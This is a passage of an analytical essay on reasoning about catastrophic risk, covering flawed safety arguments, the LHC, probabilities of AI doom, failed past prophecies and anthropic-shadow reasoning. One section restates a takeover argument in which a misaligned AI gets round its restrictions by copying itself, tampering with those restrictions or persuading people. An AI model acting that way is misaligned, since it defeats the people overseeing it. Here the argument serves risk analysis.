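Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human being is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of catastrophe itself, one must allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

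P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The first product is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A proof that catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero, so the second product remains, and Bethe's "impossible" needs the same correction.

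One in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research in which journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists may be more careful, but they also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the background theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

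RHIC's safety case had a flaw too. One influential analysis put the risk of a certain kind of disaster there below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, far more than the risk the argument was meant to bound. After RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a real danger.

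The formula is difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the calculation above, changing that estimate from one in a thousand to one in a billion brings the total back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but they still applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume that without a further argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not settle the question.

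Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, they say, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster. The risk given a flaw therefore depends largely on whether anyone can describe a believable route to catastrophe, which is exactly what people disagree about with AI.

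Having several independent arguments is a better remedy than guessing, because one error then doesn't invalidate the whole case. Giddings and Mangano offered three. The first is that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge and stop in the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. If they somehow lose their charge, the white dwarfs show that they are harmless.

### Whether AI allows the same kind of calculation

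Nobody has produced a comparable safety case for superintelligence. We can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws, but no such laws describe what a superintelligence would want or do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this difference as one of degree, comparing warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers must often estimate probabilities from expert judgement. That is a reason to use rough numbers when a decision cannot wait, but they are still not the kind of result CERN had.

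In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need in order to do better. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Their extreme version, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction.

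The argument they examine for it runs as follows. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because things like happiness or being alive are very hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. People depend on those surroundings, so they die if the AI goes far enough. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI, because it can copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, persuade people to act for it or do something its designers never foresaw.

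To explain what a model must contain, Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice has built a rocket and pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. An exact prediction of the flight would settle this, but they may not know the necessary mathematics, or nobody may have invented it yet. A cruder model might be enough, but one in which the Moon stands still is useless, even if it is accurate in every other respect, because it leaves out the motion on which Bob's objection depends.

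Each step of the argument about AI likewise requires something of a model:

- Human concerns cannot be built in as simple labels. A world where the AI chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually any part of the environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. In one boat-racing game used in AI research the boat can crash, but that isn't enough.
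- The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions, such as influencing other agents or copying itself.

The modeller must also have made a real attempt to represent the world accurately. Finally, a rigorous result requires a model simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove it is one. Some versions of poker are simple enough, but they lack nearly everything else on the list. The real world has every feature on the list but is far too complicated to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest that any model with all of those features may be too. Since experiments might mean building ever more powerful AI, they conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

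They offer this as a possibility and have not proved it. They also take no position on whether their law is true. Even if the law is true, it implies actual extinction only if AI can pursue a goal with unlimited power, which may be unachievable. They acknowledge that researchers might split the problem into independent parts and learn something from a manageable model of each.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showed that a spreading fire in the atmosphere would lack the surplus of energy it needs, even on assumptions that favored it, so they didn't have to model the whole atmosphere. A fairly simple calculation might also rule out an AI catastrophe if somebody found something that every route to one needs and that no AI could obtain. The conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set out apply to models for testing one argument *for* extinction, so they don't exclude a limit of this kind. But nobody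 has proposed a limit that is nearly as widely accepted as the conservation of energy is among physicists. The cosmic-ray argument is no easier to copy, because we know of no earlier superintelligences that existed without doing harm.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to estimate the probability of doom without building a formal model. They treat the four ways for humanity to survive, described earlier, as barriers: the difficulty of the science, a ban, harmless goals and oversight. Any one of these would be enough to save us, so doom requires all four to fail. Its probability is the product of four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that any earlier barriers have failed.

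If each of the four barriers has a 50 percent chance of holding once the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. The table shows this case and four others that Cappelen and colleagues work out, with the conditional chance for each barrier.

| View | Science too hard | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
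| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mostly trusts AI's goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mostly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each barrier as the pessimist, but their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper mistakenly calls this a gap in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.) Even a range of 5 to 25 percent for each barrier's chance of holding gives a probability of doom from about 32 to 81 percent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 percent, which is an arithmetic error.

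Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of doom is probably at least 5 percent, and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident that something will prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that scientific obstacles or a ban will stop powerful AI from appearing. To keep the probability of doom below 5 percent, the chance that harmless goals or oversight would prevent doom if powerful AI did appear must be above 75 percent. This challenge to optimists is useful but less demanding than it sounds, since many of them are that confident that engineers will solve the problem.

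The 5 percent figure also depends on the list of barriers being nearly complete. Cappelen and colleagues mention some other ways to survive, such as several hostile AIs holding one another in check, but leave them out of the calculation. If a fifth barrier had a 50 percent chance of holding after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues fairly say they see no obvious reason why such additions would vindicate the strong optimist, but one addition could be enough to take the moderate optimist below 5 percent.

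Other considerations raise the figure. An AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to oversee, so the barriers may tend to fail together. If the moderate optimist gave oversight only a 20 percent chance of working once the AI's goals had turned out to be dangerous, the probability of doom would rise to 10 percent. The period covered also matters, and Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a few thousand years. They argue that even if safety methods usually keep up with new capabilities, there will be dangerous intervals when they don't, and the risk from these accumulates. A risk of 1 percent per decade would come to about 63 percent over a thousand years. Someone who gives a much lower probability of doom may be thinking only about the next 20 years.

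This calculation cannot settle whether AI will destroy us, because nobody has measured its inputs as the physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen, but people can use it to find where they disagree. We can ask a critic who puts the chance of doom at 1 percent which barriers she is relying on. If she relies on them all equally, she must give each about a 68 percent chance of holding. Evidence about one barrier, such as a treaty that collapses or an oversight method that works, then changes her total by an amount anyone can check.

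The correction for flawed arguments also applies here, and it reduces extreme confidence on either side. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone's reasoning about AI is badly wrong, and the risk of doom in that case is 10 percent, the strong optimist's estimate rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent, roughly fifty times as much. The moderate optimist's estimate rises only from 6.25 percent to 6.4 percent. A pessimist whose argument implies a 99 percent chance of doom should come down to about 95 percent, which makes survival more than five times as likely as the argument implies.

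## The record of past predictions of doom

Nobody can yet calculate the risk from AI the way physicists calculated the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, so many people judge predictions of AI catastrophe by the record of similar predictions. They argue that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong, so those who now predict a catastrophe from AI are probably wrong too. This argument is an induction, an inference from past cases to the next one, and it appeals to people partly because they can make it without knowing anything about AI.

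### Putting a number on the induction

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for this kind of inference. If something has happened in s out of n past cases, the probability that it happens in the next case is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they all have the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the start. Suppose a historian finds 200 predictions of the end of the world, all of them false. The rule then gives the next one a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. That is about a tenth of the 5 percent that Cappelen and his colleagues thought a probable minimum for AI doom. The rule never reaches Andreessen's zero, however many predictions fail.

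The historian's 200 cases are unlikely to be independent. Between 1980 and 1995 Leland Jensen, who led a small Baha'i sect, set twenty dates for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. Ten prophets who each set twenty dates would account for all 200 cases. If the historian then counts each prophet once, there are only ten failures, and the next prophet has a 1/12 chance (8.3 percent) of being right.

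Jensen also has little in common with an AI researcher, so one might prefer to compare AI with other technologies. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes eight ways that many people have expected industrial technology to end civilization: the new weapons of the 1920s and 1930s, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, running out of resources, pollution and global warming. None has ended civilization, which gives 1/10. But three of the eight depend on a large nuclear war, which has not happened, and global warming is still going on. Without those four, the figure is 1/6.

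Predictions of AI catastrophe could also be compared with specialists' warnings of serious harm in their own fields, some of which came true. There is no agreed list of these warnings, but if there were 20 and 5 had been right, Laplace's rule would put the chance of the next one being right at 6/22, or about 27%.

| Class of past cases | Cases | Came true | Probability for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
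| Predictions of the end, counting every date (invented count) | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| The same predictions, counting each prophet once (invented count) | 10 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Technological apocalypses described in Palladium | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| The same, without nuclear war and global warming | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Specialists' warnings of serious harm (invented count) | 20 | 5 | 27% |

The last row is about serious harm, so it doesn't give the chance of extinction. The figures for technology are high mainly because there are so few cases. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, and eight failures don't move it far. Someone who started at 1 percent, as if she had already seen one success in 100 cases, would be at 1/108, or about 0.9 percent, after the same eight failures.

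Someone unsure which class is right can average the figures, weighting each by how much she trusts it. If she gives the 200 prophecies 80 percent of the weight and Palladium's eight cases 20 percent, she gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.4 percent. That is nearly five times the figure from the prophecies alone, so even modest doubt about whether AI belongs with Jensen's Armageddons raises the estimate considerably.

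### Some forecasts that failed

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State, predicted that Christ would return and purify the earth by fire between March 1843 and March 1844. He based this on the Book of Daniel, which says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took each day to mean a year and counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem. When the predicted period ended, Miller briefly adopted 18 April 1844, and a fellow preacher, Samuel Snow, then calculated that the day would be 22 October. Many believers gave away their possessions. One believer, Henry Emmons, waited through 22 October and the next morning, then lay in bed for two days, "sick with disappointment".

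Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist known for his research on butterflies, made forecasts about things that anyone could measure. He and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* (1968) in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. The book said that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". In 1970 Ehrlich told CBS News that the end would come within 15 years, and that he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. Famine killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of war, so the book's figure was at least forty times too high.

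Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions. The book does present them only as possibilities, but what he said to CBS was an unconditional prediction with a deadline. His alarm also did harm by adding to enthusiasm for population control. In 1975 alone, India sterilized more than eight million people, when many Indian states were requiring sterilization in return for water, electricity or ration cards.

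The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, and in 1980 offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

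Simon was also lucky. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tried the same bet on other periods between 1900 and 2008, and found that he would have won only 38 percent of the time. The bet is therefore weaker evidence against Ehrlich than the fact that the famines he predicted didn't happen. Losing did little harm to his standing among scientists. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, a tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a "visionary". Demsas (2026) thought this absurd in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

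The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors made a more precise population forecast than Ehrlich. Their 1960 paper in *Science* gave the date of doomsday as 13 November 2026. They expected the food supply to hold up but thought the population would keep accelerating towards infinity, until people were "squeezed to death" (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive and many governments worried about falling birth rates. A finite planet can't hold infinitely many people, so the population was certain to depart from the trend before that date, but nobody could tell from the trend whether this would happen through disaster or because families chose to have fewer children.

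The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast about nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1950 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would fall back into barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single government would control the world's major weapons. By the end of 2000, none of the three had happened. Russell might have answered that half a century of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war was the unforeseeable thing.

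An older warning about war was partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that European civilization would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air power. War came seven years later, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets three centuries earlier. Europe recovered. Someone who ignored Baldwin because such prophecies always fail would have correctly expected civilization to survive, but would not have foreseen how destructive the next thirteen years would be.

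### What believers do when the day passes

Critics who compare AI pessimists with a cult often assume that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the psychologists, the group had hardly tried to recruit anyone before then, but it now decided that its own goodness had saved the world and eagerly began spreading the news.

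*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with newly opened archives, including the researchers' own notes, and concluded that its central claims were false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. The book reports that apparently no editor published their first announcement of the flood, but a magazine printed it in September 1954. Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a salesman in early December, and the psychologists counted this as part of a period of minimal recruiting. She did much the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after a first promised rescue had failed, and the psychologists gave this as an example of vigorous recruiting. After the flood failed to arrive, Martin recanted and her group broke up.

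Riecken also helped cause the behaviour he was there to observe. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and announced that his doubts had gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the world being saved. A commenter on the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* remarked that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a better example of their theory than the cult was, because their prediction failed and they then set about winning converts to it.

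Kelly's evidence concerns one group, so it doesn't refute the wider theory that people adjust their beliefs to escape inner conflict. But later studies of other groups mostly didn't find the surge of recruiting. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s didn't see it, and failed dates led to less recruiting among the Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) reviewed the published cases and found that the most common result of a failed prophecy was the end of the group. Groups that based their date on the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

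Many of Miller's followers gave up their beliefs, and others set new dates in 1845. Some decided that 22 October had been the right day but that they had mistaken the event, which had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this last group. Their reinterpretation is a good example of what Popper called a conventionalist stratagem, but these cases don't suggest that most people who expect a catastrophe would respond the same way.

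### Coffee and other scares

Some versions of the argument from history use a single example. LeCun compared fears of AI to the old fear of coffee, when kings and queens thought coffee houses would breed revolution. Scott Alexander replied in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the parallel argument that because somebody once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, AI must be a kind of fish. One groundless fear shows only that some fears are groundless, which was already known.

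How strongly an example supports a conclusion depends on how it was chosen. Suppose we pick a past scare at random and it proves to have been groundless. The chance of this was 90 percent if 90 percent of scares are groundless, and 50 percent if only half are, so the result favours the first view by a likelihood ratio of 1.8. But someone who goes looking for a groundless scare will find one in either case, so her example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for either view.

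A longer list of scares has the same weakness unless somebody also lists the dangers that people ignored. Alexander mentions tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which did great harm before most people worried enough about them. To conclude that a new fear is probably groundless, we would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thought that nobody had counted them, and that doing so might be impossible in principle. A fair count would certainly be hard, because historians can find the speeches and headlines from a false alarm but may find no warnings about a danger that nobody noticed.

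Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligence is possible.

The fear of coffee had some basis. Alexander notes that people who met in coffee houses helped organize the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. The blogger algon33 argued more generally in October 2025 that past alarmists were often right about the effects they named. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now can recite an epic poem. In algon33's view, the alarmists were wrong to expect general ruin, because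 the benefits outweighed the losses.

These examples are as hand-picked as the coffee story, and some are doubtful. The essay offers no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Ehrlich is a clear counterexample, since the effect he predicted was famine on an enormous scale. But after the metals bet, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another, on 15 trends they expected to get worse, such as global temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide. Simon refused, saying that such trends were only indirect measures of human welfare. He would have lost on 11 of the 15.

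This pattern gives some reason to treat the parts of a warning differently. Earlier false predictions of the end of the world are a poor reason to doubt a critic who says that AI will displace certain workers or that models will sometimes deceive their users. But algon33's cases don't support the further claim that everyone will die, because in all of them the predicted effect occurred and civilization survived.

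### Why people keep predicting the end

The sceptics' case is stronger when they can explain why people would keep making such predictions even if none were true. Landau-Taylor traces the habit to the First World War, which convinced much of the public that technology would eventually destroy civilization. Since then, he argues, specific fears have followed a similar course. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Some of them then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, based on much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the prediction without the caveats. After waiting twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

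On this account, the usual mistake is to infer that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle. Landau-Taylor finds the same mistake in warnings about AI, and complains that the more careful writers protect themselves by speaking only of scenarios. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, has a year in its title, but a note later added at the top says that 2027 was only the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that the authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

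If Landau-Taylor is right that the public wants stories of doom whatever the facts are, then a popular prediction of doom is about as likely to appear when there is no danger as when there is. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the fact that many people are frightened of AI should hardly raise anyone's estimate of the danger, but it shouldn't lower it either. Landau-Taylor accepts this. He thinks technology might destroy civilization one day, and that each prediction should be examined on its technical merits.

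His list does less to discredit the earlier warnings than he suggests. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and it remains untested because no such war has happened. People may also have prevented some disasters by heeding the warnings, as they did with the ozone layer. His explanation applies best to the public, and less clearly to people who build AI systems and have a financial interest in sounding more optimistic.

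### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Critics can also examine a particular forecaster's record. Yudkowsky no longer gives dates, but he gave several in his twenties. In 2022, soon after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die, the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected some of those dates in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

By 1999 Yudkowsky was arguing that advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would probably arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010", and would by default lead to human extinction. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first intended to build a superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 he expected his own small team to produce an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010",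 but neither technology arrived by the dates he gave.

A later forecast has failed in part. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using some deep insights, and little computing power, to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content would matter more, and the systems of the 2020s, which companies train on huge amounts of both, are much closer to what he described. Hanson also praised a hand-coded knowledge project that failed. Yudkowsky's idea that AI would help to improve AI has held up better, since leading laboratories now use their models to do this.

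Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that people should not give his estimates more weight than those of others who have thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, and later conceded that he had not done enough to support the second conclusion. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he wrote about nanotechnology. Garfinkel still thought the episode informative, because few people that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then help set up an organization to prevent it, and because the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes today.

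A critic in the discussion answered that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. Several of his side's broad forecasts about AI did come true, as described earlier, but Garfinkel points out that people can reach a view early by going beyond the evidence.

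The method of correcting for flawed arguments shows roughly how much this record should count. Suppose a reader had adopted Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence in doom. If she now decides there is a 50 percent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk in that case is 5 percent, her estimate falls to 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 5, or 52 percent. If she puts the chance that he is badly wrong at 90 percent, it falls to about 14 percent. Yudkowsky's record is therefore a strong reason not to adopt his near-certainty on trust. It matters much less to people who worry about AI for their own reasons, such as Garfinkel, who in 2022 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

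### How far to discount the next prediction

A person who knew nothing about AI except that some people expected it to destroy humanity could reasonably start by giving that outcome a probability of a few percent or less. The table's figures for doom range from 0.5 to 17 percent, but the higher ones depend more on Laplace's starting assumption than on history. Moving from 2 percent to even odds requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 49. That evidence has to come from studying AI, since further study of Miller or Ehrlich could not supply it.

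Predictions that confidently give a date deserve more suspicion than general warnings. Miller, Ehrlich, von Foerster and the young Yudkowsky all said roughly when disaster would come, and all were wrong, whether they had worked from scripture or from a graph. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people who give dates, because nobody can prove a person wrong who only says "some day".

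## Why the historical record may mislead

Any list of past predictions of human extinction contains only failures, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to write the list. Warnings of smaller disasters can look like failures when people act on them and prevent the disaster. Defenders of predictions of AI catastrophe can use either point against the argument from failed prophecies, but both are easy to overuse.

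### Nobody records an extinction

Suppose a civilization has survived ten dangers, each of which someone predicted would kill everyone. All ten may have been harmless, or each may have had a 50 percent chance of causing extinction. The civilization was certain to survive all ten in the first case and had a 1 in 1,024 chance (1 in 2¹⁰) in the second, but survivors in either case would see ten failed predictions.

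Suppose a survivor at first thought the two worlds equally likely. If she may count her own survival as evidence, her probability for the dangerous world falls from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. If she may not, because she could never have observed anything else, it stays at 50 percent. The chance that an eleventh danger of the same kind kills everyone is about 0.05 percent on the first view and 25 percent on the second.

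Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that estimates of risk from the historical record are too low for a reason of this kind. They consider one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, in some past period. It had a probability P of happening, and if it happened, humanity had a probability Q of surviving. We could be here today because there was no eruption, which has a probability of 1 − P, or because there was one and people survived it, which has a probability of PQ. Among all the histories that lead to people like us, the share containing an eruption is therefore:

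PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, this comes to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate that survivors typically find in their past. The gap grows as Q gets smaller, and if Q is zero, no survivor finds a trace of the event. For example, geologists could not find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because nobody would have survived to look for it. Ćirković and colleagues call this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" here means related to the existence of observers). They conclude that we should place no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

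### Using the age of the Earth

One way around the problem is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) examined how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. They pointed out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, even though we would have survived to observe most such collapses.

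This doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most regions of space would not last long enough to produce late planets, so nearly all observers would live on early ones. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region lasts until then if the average wait for a disaster is τ. An observer would have less than a 5 percent chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours if τ were less than 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1 percent chance if it were less than 1.1 billion. They concluded that the risk is at most about one in a billion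 per year.

Tegmark and Bostrom first applied their argument from the Earth's late formation to other disasters as well as vacuum decay. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, late planets are as likely as early ones to last the few billion years that observers need to evolve, so we can't infer anything about the danger from the Earth's late formation. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. They also say that their limits on the risk do not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, which would include a catastrophe caused by AI.

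### Whether survival counts as evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that there is no bias to correct for. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But a high rate of deadly eruptions also makes it unlikely that anyone survives, so survival is evidence that the rate is low. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out.

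Suppose a planet's history divides into eleven periods, and its geologists find exactly one eruption. The true chance of an eruption in each period might be 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, and each eruption has a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. The inhabitants are about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the low rate. Among planets whose inhabitants survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the high rate, which is the effect Ćirković and his colleagues noticed. Together, the evidence favours the low rate by 280/3.9, or about 72 to 1. The geologists would get the same ratio by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

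This works only if people may count their own survival as evidence, and one objection is that they could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with the example of a woman who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which normally isn't evidence about whether the pond has smaller ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine whether she has evidence about small fish.

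He also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from a Mars where nothing threatens extinction. She could have watched everyone on Earth die, so their survival over many generations is clearly evidence for her that eruptions there seldom cause extinction. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could affect what either should conclude about volcanoes.

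Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the main rival rules give the same answer in this case. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your world. The self-indication assumption also treats worlds with more observers as more probable. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to a Cold War that humanity had either a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of surviving. Once we know that humanity survived, both rules favour the safer world by 90 to 1. The answers match because the post assumes that all surviving worlds have the same total population. If a dangerous world were also likely to end sooner, the rules could give different answers.

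Whether to treat our existence as evidence or assume it from the start is still partly open, and *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same dispute about the origin of life. The essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the anthropic shadow to failed predictions, including those about AI, and concludes that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." But if survival doesn't count as evidence, a prophet who had predicted everyone's death on nineteen different dates would be just as credible on the twentieth, which is hard to accept. It seems better to count each date that passes against him.

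Survivors should put little weight on the fact that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, because they could not have been alive to observe anything else. Their survival is evidence, but only about dangers like those they actually faced, and these do not include superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if the critics are wrong, the anthropic shadow applies only to extinction, or to disasters that would have prevented observers from evolving. Most of the failed prophets in the previous section predicted lesser disasters. If Paul Ehrlich's famines had come, billions of people would have been alive to record them, so their absence is ordinary evidence that he was wrong. A permanent loss of human control to AI would also leave people alive to look back on it.

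Some writers forget this limit. *we live in the luckiest timeline* says that our survival gives us "basically zero insight" about existential risks, and mentions the Cold War and COVID. One reply was that it is very hard to make a pathogen that kills literally everyone, because too many populations are isolated. Almost any severe pandemic would therefore leave survivors who could record it. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* makes the same point about nuclear war, crediting Michael Vassar. If large nuclear wars were common and seldom killed everyone, most people born into such a world would find one in their past, but we find none in ours.

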